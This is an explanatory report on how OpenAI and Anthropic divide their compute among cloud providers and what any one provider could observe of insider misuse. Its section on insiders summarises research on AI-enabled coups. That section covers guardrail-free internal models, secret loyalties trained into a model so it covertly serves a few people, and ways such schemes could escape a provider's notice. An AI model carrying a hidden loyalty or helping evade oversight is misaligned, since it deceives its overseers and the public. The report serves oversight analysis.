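# How frontier AI labs split their computing across cloud providers, and what any one provider can still see

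## Why a cloud provider might notice what insiders at an AI lab do with its computers

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. They do most of their work on computers they rent from the large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and a growing number of specialist firms. A lab can do very little without compute, the computing power used to build or run AI models.

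If a small group inside a lab used the lab's models for purposes that the board, the rest of the staff or the law would not allow, the work would often run in another company's data center, and that company might notice. Its chances of noticing depend partly on how much of the lab's work it hosts, and both labs now spread their work across many companies.

### Accelerators, data centres and rental contracts

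An accelerator is a chip built for the kind of arithmetic that AI models need, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described frontier models as the product of clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and some sites have since grown far larger. By late October 2025, Anthropic's model Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). The data center complex, Project Rainier, spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi and needs roughly a gigawatt of electricity.

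A data centre houses such chips in large numbers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. Building one costs a lot up front, and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones, so labs have mostly rented. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024. The customer runs its own software on the rented machines over a network, while the provider keeps them working. Because the provider sells raw computing capacity rather than a finished AI product, it has little need to know what the customer is computing.

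The largest contracts also make the bill, the most obvious clue to a lab's activity, less informative. Many contain a minimum commitment, a fixed sum that the customer owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports, citing Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, that the company has promised Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 on those terms. Up to that minimum, the lab can owe the same for a busy month as for an idle one, so a provider that wanted to know how heavily the lab was using its chips would have to look at the machines.

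Epoch AI estimates that the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it, which comes to two or three million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

### What a lab does with its compute

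The first stage of building a model is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data while thousands of accelerators work in sync. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as solving a maths problem or repairing a program, and the training software adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Researchers also run experiments, often smaller training runs that test an idea before they use it in a large one. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Most people use it through a chatbot, but a lab's own staff also run models to write code, analyse results or generate training data. Much of the worry about insiders concerns this internal use.

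The final training run of a released model can take up a small part of a lab's research and development compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data (training material written by models), basic research and similar work. A smaller final run also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller development effort. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run, but probably more over its whole development, including experiments.

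Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 per cent of that went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. Because that figure combines all three, outsiders can't tell from it how much compute Anthropic's staff use when they run Claude themselves. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

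Different kinds of work share machines as well as accounts. Albergotti reported that most chips at Project Rainier did inference, but that Anthropic switched a portion of them to training runs in the evening and paused those runs when customer demand rose during the day. An outsider looking for misuse therefore has to find it in a workload that changes from hour to hour and consists largely of experiments, where odd-looking jobs are normal.

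### How insiders could turn a model into power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest statement of the insider threat. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, and they see the greatest danger in heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Their argument concerns models that surpass top human experts at things like strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. They considered such models far beyond the systems of April 2025.

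A lab's staff can use a model months before the public, often in a "helpful-only" version that has few safety guardrails. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Forethought's report came out four months later. Forethought expects labs to restrict even most employees' access as models grow more dangerous, but a chief executive may be able to demand unrestricted and unmonitored use.

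A single copy of such a model can serve as a very good adviser, but the group has to run many copies to get the work of an organisation done. Forethought estimates that a lab could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if the models are as efficient as a human brain by then. Extra compute can also improve each answer. When OpenAI let its o1 model compute for longer, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from around 20 per cent to around 80. Senior people influence how a lab allocates its compute, so they could give their own projects more of it and, in effect, a stronger model than anyone else has.

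The other route is for the group to train its own version. It might strip out the guardrails or build in a secret loyalty, so that the model appears to serve everyone while covertly advancing the interests of a few. Forethought thinks this would be very hard to do unnoticed while many human engineers take part in training, and much easier once AI systems do most of the engineering. It recommends stricter safeguards, such as sign-off from more people, for activities that use large amounts of compute, because these activities are more likely to produce a powerful model without guardrails or a loyalty that others cannot detect.

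Both routes take compute, and much of it is on another firm's premises, so a provider might be able to serve as a check. The check would work best against schemes that need a lot of additional computing, such as a large private workforce of AI systems or a separate model trained on the side. But if one copy of a model could find the decisive flaw in a military computer system, the group would need hardly any compute, and a provider would have nothing to notice. The group could also put a secret loyalty into the lab's next official model during a training run that everyone knows about and that the lab would have carried out anyway, in which case the provider would see only the scheduled run.

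### Why an outside firm might succeed where colleagues fail

Inside a lab, the people who could stop a senior figure from misusing computing power are mostly colleagues, security staff and the board. Forethought fears that these restraints will weaken together as AI systems take over the colleagues' work and leaders remove the controls that hinder them. It has more confidence in safeguards that no one person can remove, such as government oversight. A cloud provider has some of the same independence because its engineers do not answer to the lab's chief executive, who cannot order them to delete their logs.

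Forethought does not develop this idea. It asks labs to share information about "how compute is being used", but it does not list cloud providers among the outsiders it would trust with dangerous capabilities or with logs of their use. That list includes auditors, legislators, journalists and foreign officials. Forethought comes closest to the idea in a footnote about keeping the industry's layers run by separate companies, which suggests encouraging specialist companies that adapt models and sell access to them, and discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips.

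Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers can oversee their customers, and propose that governments regulate AI partly through them. They argue that hardware suits this purpose because an outsider can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. They liken providers to banks, which keep records, verify identities and block illicit payments. Their concern is a company that breaks a rule, like a dishonest customer of the bank. An insider is more like the finance director of an honest customer, who moves money from the company's account with a valid signature. The bank's identity check would not catch this, because the customer is genuine.

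### Seeing and acting

Heim and colleagues distinguish several roles for a provider. It can observe a customer by keeping records of usage and verifying what the customer does, and it can act by restricting or ending the customer's access. Reporting to an authority falls between the two, since the provider passes on what it has seen and leaves the decision to someone else. For insider misuse, one might add the simpler step of calling the lab to ask about the activity. That could help a good deal if the call reached someone who wasn't involved in the misuse, but very little if it reached one of the insiders responsible.

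A provider may notice unusual activity and be unable to act on it. Suppose its engineers see that a block of chips reserved for customer traffic has been used for something else on three weekends. If the contract lets the lab run any lawful job, they have no grounds to intervene, and the provider may have strong reasons not to look for any. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9 per cent. Amazon also expects payments for compute. A provider with that much money involved will be inclined to accept a reassuring explanation.

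Every provider can physically switch off its machines. But unless it can tell one job from another, it can only cut off the whole customer or a block of chips, which would also disrupt businesses that rely on Claude or ChatGPT. Few providers would do that based only on a suspicion.

Anthropic takes its suppliers' power seriously for commercial reasons. In its prospectus, it warns that dependence on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its chips, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic also says in the filing that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" because they sell Claude to their own customers. This knowledge of the business would not help anyone spot a misused cluster.

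### Three things to see

A provider might see at least three things about a lab's computing: how much compute the lab uses, what kind of work it does, and who ordered a given job and for what purpose. It can know the first without knowing the other two. Heim and colleagues are fairly confident that providers can tell how much compute a customer uses, and think they could probably develop ways to recognise some kinds of work, such as a large training run, from data they already have. A provider can't learn finer details, such as what data a model trains on, unless it can look at the customer's code and data.

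If a group at OpenAI had taken one per cent of the company's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had the equivalent of 20,000 to 30,000 H100s, on Epoch AI's figures. That is within the range that Heim and colleagues gave for an entire frontier cluster in 2024, but it is a small enough share of the lab's work that it could be mistaken for a busy week. If the group used chips that the lab already rented, the amount under contract would not change, and the provider would have to know what those chips normally did to notice anything unusual.

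Knowing whether chips are doing training or inference would help a provider if chips set aside for customers began to train a model. It would help much less if the group only ran a model on questions of political strategy, because that is inference, like most of the work at a site such as Rainier. The job would also run under the lab's own credentials, so the provider would attribute it to the lab no matter who ordered it. The job's purpose is even harder to determine. Forethought concedes that even an AI system asked to help train an unguarded model would struggle to tell a plot from legitimate safety research, which sometimes needs such models. A provider that sees only power draw and network traffic has far less information than that system, which could at least read the request.

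For several years OpenAI ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud alone, so Microsoft was in a position to know how much computing the lab did in total. It is much less clear whether Microsoft could have told who at OpenAI was behind a given job, or why they ran it. If no single provider now hosts nearly all of a lab's work, there may no longer be an outside firm that can see the total.

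## How OpenAI went from one cloud provider to many

Microsoft once held two kinds of exclusivity over OpenAI, one covering where OpenAI could buy compute and the other where it could sell its products. Press accounts often conflate them. Microsoft gave up the first in two steps during 2025 and the second in April 2026. The exclusivity over compute matters more for outside oversight because it determined whether Microsoft's data centres hosted all of OpenAI's work or only some of it.

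### Exclusive supply, 2019 to 2024

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) wrote that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider". OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and Microsoft (2019) announced that the two companies would jointly build supercomputers there for training and running models.

The broadest statement of the arrangement came in January 2023, when Microsoft (2023) promised that Azure would "power all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". This covered the experiments and training runs of OpenAI's own staff as well as customer traffic, including requests that other companies' software sent to its models through the API. Any large block of OpenAI's rented chips that an insider diverted that year would therefore have belonged to Microsoft.

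In June 2024, while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Oracle (2024) announced that the three companies would extend the Azure platform onto Oracle's cloud to give OpenAI more capacity. The deal did not break the exclusive contract, because Microsoft was a party to it and OpenAI received the capacity as part of Azure. OpenAI then clarified that it still trained its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, The Decoder reported.

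### How Microsoft gave up exclusive supply

On 21 January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to fund AI infrastructure. The same day, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity had become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it.

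Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The work it first allowed to leave was therefore mostly internal, which is also where most of the worry about insiders lies. The OpenAI API, which carries customer traffic, stayed exclusive to Azure by contract. Microsoft, which sold access to the same models through its own service, had an ordinary commercial reason to keep the API.

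Through its right of first refusal, Microsoft presumably also learned of large purchases OpenAI planned, even those it turned down, because it could use the right only if it knew what OpenAI meant to buy. The companies have not published how much OpenAI had to tell Microsoft.

That right lasted nine months. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement that ended it and committed OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI could then rent computing from any provider without asking Microsoft first.

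The October agreement only slightly loosened the rules on where OpenAI could sell its products. OpenAI could put products other than APIs on any cloud and offer API access to American national security customers wherever they kept their data. All other API products had to stay on Azure until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence.

### What changed in April 2026

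On 27 April 2026, before that milestone was reached, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms that let OpenAI serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI already had the right to buy compute from other providers, and the published terms include no new right to do so.

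This deal first let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds, but OpenAI had already signed large contracts with Microsoft's rivals. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, pointed to its existing deals with Amazon and Google, and thought the new terms seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening. The deal is often described as first letting OpenAI use other clouds at all. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), for example, described it as allowing the company to "go beyond Microsoft's Azure", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that OpenAI had done all its computing on Azure until then.

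The best evidence that the two exclusivities were separate comes from February 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without keeping track of earlier ones. This included stateless requests that came through the Amazon partnership. The companies also confirmed that OpenAI could commit to additional compute elsewhere. OpenAI could therefore rent Amazon's chips by the gigawatt, but it could not use them to answer stateless API requests.

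The partnership still strained the sales rule because Amazon was to be the only outside cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Foley recalls that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal without going to court. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* presents the April agreement as the solution, because it left OpenAI contractually free to keep its promises to Amazon.

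The sales rule also affected what Microsoft could see, because requiring API requests to run on Azure ensured that Microsoft hosted one large category of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI can now move that traffic as well. Under the published terms, Microsoft's status as primary cloud partner means that products ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. The companies mention no minimum share of OpenAI's computing.

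### Why OpenAI wanted other suppliers

The best documented reason OpenAI added cloud providers is a shortage of computing capacity. When it took on Oracle's capacity in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this would let the company "continue to scale". By January 2025 he had complained several times about a lack of capacity, according to heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. Mint reports that OpenAI turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle in 2025 to meet heavy demand.

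OpenAI was also uneasy about depending on one company. According to a March 2026 CNBC report relayed by Mint, OpenAI told investors in a document that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, or if OpenAI failed to find other partners. A spokesperson told CNBC that this was a standard legal disclosure and that similar language had been in place for years. The warning may therefore be weak evidence of OpenAI's strategy, but the risk was real. Microsoft has listed OpenAI among its competitors since 2024, and a company that buys most of its computing from a competitor is in a poor position to bargain.

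The evidence on price is more indirect. Several suppliers have offered OpenAI something on top of the computing:

- AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, granted OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million of its shares at one cent each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).
- Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI in the same month that OpenAI enlarged its order with Amazon's cloud.
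- OpenAI also holds warrants on shares in Cerebras, a smaller chip company, to which it has lent $1 billion. The German investor site AktienCheck reports this in *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026).

OpenAI could not have obtained such terms from Microsoft's rivals if it had been required to buy everything from Microsoft. It has also been widening its choice of chips. In June 2026 it announced its own chip, designed with Broadcom, and it has since made plans to buy Google's TPUs, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips in its first move away*, which cites a report by The Information.

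Nothing in the published agreements with Microsoft, or in the investor document as CNBC described it, indicates that OpenAI also wanted fewer outsiders to see its work. This is weak evidence against that motive, since a company would be unlikely to announce it. But a shortage of chips and an awkward dependence on a competitor would be enough to explain the contracts.

### The other suppliers

Reports of AI capacity often mix plans, signed contracts and working machines. OpenAI's agreements with chipmakers show how far apart these can be. AktienCheck counts 26 gigawatts' worth of chips across three of them, but regards only one as a firm contract:

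- **Nvidia:** 10 gigawatts, under a letter of intent that binds neither side.
- **Broadcom:** 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, for delivery by the end of 2029. The companies have never published the financial terms.
- **AMD:** 6 gigawatts, under a binding contract from October 2025. OpenAI can use its warrants only as deliveries reach agreed milestones, and by the end of September 2026 none had taken effect.

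Adding these gigawatts to the capacity in OpenAI's cloud contracts risks double counting, because a cloud provider whose contract is already in the count may house and run the chips. TensorWave, a neocloud (a provider that mainly rents accelerators for AI), will house and run some of the AMD chips. On 16 November 2026, it announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). TensorWave has 35 megawatts installed today, according to Nexithon Technologies, so it must grow about thirteenfold by early 2028 to supply that capacity.

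In November 2026, Oracle said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra there, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. Oracle and OpenAI plan further American sites totaling 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI has also begun to lease whole sites. In August 2026, it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

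The table below covers the firms other than Microsoft that provide OpenAI with machines or sites. Most of the dollar amounts come from AktienCheck, which warns that many are upper limits. The cancellation information comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally of suppliers' filings and company announcements. "Contracted" means the parties have signed, and "delivered" means OpenAI has used the capacity.

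| Supplier | Date and term | Amount | Hardware and stated purpose | Stage by December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | From 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion in three contracts | Extra capacity to meet demand | Contracted, partly cancellable | Company figures; purpose from a press report |
| Google Cloud | Summer 2025 | No figure reported | Google's AI chips, to run OpenAI's products | Delivered in part, quantity unknown | Press reports |
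| Oracle, Abilene | First site of Stargate, announced January 2025 | One campus | Training of GPT-6 Astra | Delivered, nearly complete | Oracle's statement, relayed by the press |
| Oracle, further US sites | About five years from 2027 | About $300 billion, up to 4.5 gigawatts | New data centres for OpenAI | Contracted | Company figures and press reports |
| Amazon (AWS) | November 2025; enlarged February 2026, over eight years | $38 billion, then a further $100 billion | Includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips for certain workloads | Contracted | Company announcements, relayed by the press |
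| Cerebras | Until 2028 | More than $20 billion | Computing capacity from a specialist chipmaker | Contracted, partly cancellable | Company figures |
| SB Energy | August 2026 | 10-gigawatt campus | Lease of a data centre site | Contracted | Press report |
| TensorWave | November 2026, six years | 457 megawatts, value undisclosed | AMD MI455X chips, for OpenAI alone | Contracted; first capacity due in the first half of 2027 | Company statement, relayed by the press |

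It is hard to say how much capacity most of these suppliers already have running. AktienCheck notes that the large listed suppliers do not disclose how much of their order backlog comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't work out how much of OpenAI's orders they have delivered.

### The total, and what runs where today

AktienCheck puts OpenAI's commitments to five cloud and chip companies at about $730 billion, including $250 billion to Microsoft. Oracle accounts for roughly 41 per cent of the total, Microsoft for 34 and Amazon for 19, while CoreWeave and Cerebras have about 3 per cent each. No single company accounts for half the contract value, though Oracle and Microsoft together account for about three quarters. The total excludes Google, SB Energy and TensorWave.

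These commitments are less certain than they look. AIStockWire, which arrives at almost the same total, could not tell from the documents behind $688 billion of it whether OpenAI can cancel. Investors have begun to doubt that OpenAI can pay for everything it has ordered. In early December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below its internal plan, according to AktienCheck. That Friday, Oracle's shares fell 9.4 per cent, CoreWeave's 12.2 per cent and Cerebras's 17.7 per cent. If OpenAI had to cut back, it could again change how it divides its computing among providers, and it might first drop the contracts that are easiest to cancel.

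OpenAI's own spending plans, by contrast, have grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, but a July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Part of the increase may reflect a broader definition, because the July figure covered infrastructure as well as computing power. Neither figure is directly comparable with the $730 billion of contracts, some of which run for up to eight years.

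These sums don't show where OpenAI's work runs now. Oracle's $300 billion contract and TensorWave's capacity both start only in 2027, so Microsoft's share of OpenAI's computing in 2026 was probably larger than its 34 per cent share of the contract value. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI*. If the prospectus becomes public, it might include a breakdown by supplier, as Anthropic's does for its largest commitments.

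The training of GPT-6 Astra shows more clearly what Microsoft can no longer see. In June 2024 OpenAI still trained its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft's engineers could in principle have noticed a very large run. Oracle says OpenAI trained Astra on Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, so Microsoft would not have been able to observe that run from its own machines. Azure may have hosted some of the experiments that led up to it, and Microsoft may well host many of the model's customers.

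## How Anthropic's compute is divided and how much any one supplier holds

Much more is public about Anthropic's suppliers than about OpenAI's, because a company that wants to list on an American stock exchange has to publish details of its main contracts. The terms appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it made public on 26 October.

The prospectus describes large contracts with eight suppliers. No supplier accounts for half of the money, either by total contract value or by estimated yearly payments. But most of the payments are years away, and Broadcom, the chip company with the largest contract, probably hosts little or none of Anthropic's work.

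### The eight contracts

Tom's Hardware collected the amounts and terms below from the prospectus. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops models that compete with Claude. Google and Broadcom design the TPUs in the table, and Broadcom produces them.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Only after a default |
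| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips on AWS | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it |
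| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs on Azure | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after an unremedied breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only after an unremedied breach or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda does not secure a site in time; otherwise only after a breach or missed milestones |
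| AMD | Instinct MI450 GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | From 2027 | Only if AMD commits a material breach and fails to remedy it |

The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimum commitments, so Anthropic may pay more. The figures for SpaceXAI and Nscale are maximums. Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end the SpaceXAI contract from early 2027.

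The table also omits $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Tom's Hardware lists the sellers as "TPU providers, including Google", so the purchase cannot yet be assigned to a supplier.

Some smaller suppliers are missing too. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced a CoreWeave contract, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, to a press release from CoreWeave. Forkast reports a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta Infra in Norway for 133 megawatts of Nvidia hardware. Each contract would account for less than 2 per cent of the total, but would add another firm that holds part of the work.

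### Why Anthropic's own total is higher

The eight amounts total about $657 billion. Tom's Hardware calculated $782 billion to $807 billion because it included the later TPU capacity.

The October prospectus left Anthropic's own total blank. An amendment on 2 November put it at $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review. The next, on 10 November, raised it to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

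Anthropic's total covers purchase commitments and leases of every size through 2045, including agreements that the prospectus does not describe individually, whereas the eight contracts all end by 2036. Leases of data centre sites can run especially long. In a July filing by TeraWulf, a data centre developer, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus.

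The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without a fixed dollar commitment, according to National Law Review. These probably include the AMD contract and the later TPU capacity in the table, since neither has a fixed dollar commitment.

Removing AMD from the eight contracts leaves $637 billion, so at least $258 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from something other than the amounts in the table. Site leases, unnamed suppliers and interest on the Broadcom leases may each explain part of it. Any calculation of suppliers' shares has to leave this money out, because the published figures don't show who will receive it.

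Purchase commitments make up only about $314 billion to $320 billion of Anthropic's total, on National Law Review's figures, so nearly two thirds must be leases. This fits a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it was shifting from relying only on cloud companies towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. But Anthropic doesn't necessarily run all the machines it leases, because a cluster that a provider operates for a single customer can also count as a lease for accounting purposes.

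### Each supplier's share

A simple measure of a supplier's share is its contract value divided by the $657 billion total, but this overstates the yearly share of suppliers with long contracts. Amazon's $110 billion covers ten years, while SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion covers about three, so SpaceXAI would receive much more per year.

Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest contracts would together cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. It spread each contract's value evenly over its term, except SpaceXAI's, where it used the full monthly rate of about $3.1 billion. The same method gives each supplier's share of the yearly total.

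| Supplier | Share of the $657 billion | Estimated yearly payment | Share of the five largest by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 25% | $32 billion | 31% |
| SpaceXAI | 18% | $37 billion | 36% |
| Google | 17% | $16 billion | 15% |
| Amazon | 17% | $11 billion | 11% |
| Microsoft | 7% | $7 billion | 7% |
| Nscale | 7% | Not estimated | – |
| Lambda | 6% | Not estimated | – |
| AMD | 3% | Not estimated | – |

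SpaceXAI overtakes Broadcom in the yearly figures, and Amazon drops well behind Google, but every supplier's share is below half. Adding Nscale, Lambda and AMD to the yearly bill would lower all five shares. Even if Google supplied all of the later TPU capacity, its share of the larger total would be about a third.

The yearly result depends on a contract that could soon end. If Anthropic or SpaceXAI gave notice in 2027 and nothing replaced the capacity, Broadcom's share of the remaining four contracts would be about 49 per cent.

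These shares changed considerably within weeks. The draft that Reuters described on 29 September listed six partners and at least $518 billion, of which Broadcom's leases made up $161.2 billion, or 31 per cent. In late October the leases still came to $161.2 billion, but their share had fallen to 25 per cent because other contracts had grown and Anthropic had disclosed new ones. The ceiling on the SpaceXAI contract rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and Microsoft's minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

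The $103 billion estimate is also for a future year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. Suppliers whose capacity arrives late will therefore do a smaller share of the work in 2027 than their contracts suggest.

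A dollar also doesn't buy the same amount of computing everywhere. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent deals with Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt per year for Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware. The Norwegian deal works out at roughly $12.5 million for what Forkast describes as the same generation of hardware. Prices may vary even more between different kinds of chip. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown of its computing by chip type or power, so outsiders can't convert the shares of money into shares of computing operations.

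### Where the work ran in 2026

Anthropic's computing was probably more concentrated among a few suppliers in 2026 than its contracts were. Microsoft's minimum commitment began only in November, and AMD's first chips and most of the Broadcom capacity arrive in 2027. The "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs that Anthropic (2026) announced with Google and Broadcom in April will also start to come online in 2027.

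Amazon was already running Project Rainier for Anthropic, which said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic signed a new contract with Amazon that month and called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times. Google was catching up under an October 2025 deal for up to a million TPUs, which was to bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. Amazon may have hosted more than half of Anthropic's computing for part of this period, though the company has published nothing to confirm this.

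By the summer, Anthropic had begun to spread its spending. Its compute and infrastructure expense was roughly $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including nearly $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Observer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes that quarter's loss to $5 billion of capacity bought at short notice. If the $9.9 billion includes all of that $5 billion, short-term purchases made up about half of the quarter's compute spending. They would have provided less than half of the computing, because short-term capacity usually costs more per unit.

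Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's prospectus lists a rate of $1.25 billion a month for capacity across two clusters. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, SpaceXAI received $3.75 billion, or about 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending. SpaceXAI had no such contract before May but could have become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers by September.

### Who runs the leased TPUs

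In an ordinary cloud contract, one company owns the chips, operates the data centre and rents out the machines. Anthropic's TPU leases divide these jobs among several firms, so Broadcom's 25 per cent share of the contracts is weak evidence of what Broadcom can see.

Anthropic leases some TPUs from a company that financiers created to buy them. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In a similar deal announced on 26 October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic to lease, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

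Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Broadcom therefore has good reason to watch whether Anthropic makes its lease payments, but the reported terms give it no role in running the machines.

The operators of the buildings are harder to identify. Under Anthropic's plan for these sites, called Anthropic Direct, outside partners supply the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic aims to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it.

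An earlier account gave Anthropic a larger role. In June 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic planned to lease and manage its own data centres and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totalling over a gigawatt. The two accounts are compatible if the partners handle the power, cooling and buildings while Anthropic manages the computers inside.

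Fluidstack, a neocloud, is the most likely operator of some of the sites. It agreed to build $50 billion worth of data centres for Anthropic in Texas and New York, and was among the first outside firms to receive Google's TPUs, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. The leased TPUs will reportedly go to Texas, New York, Louisiana and Indiana, according to the investor site Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The overlap suggests but doesn't prove that Fluidstack will house some of them, and the operators in Louisiana and Indiana remain unclear.

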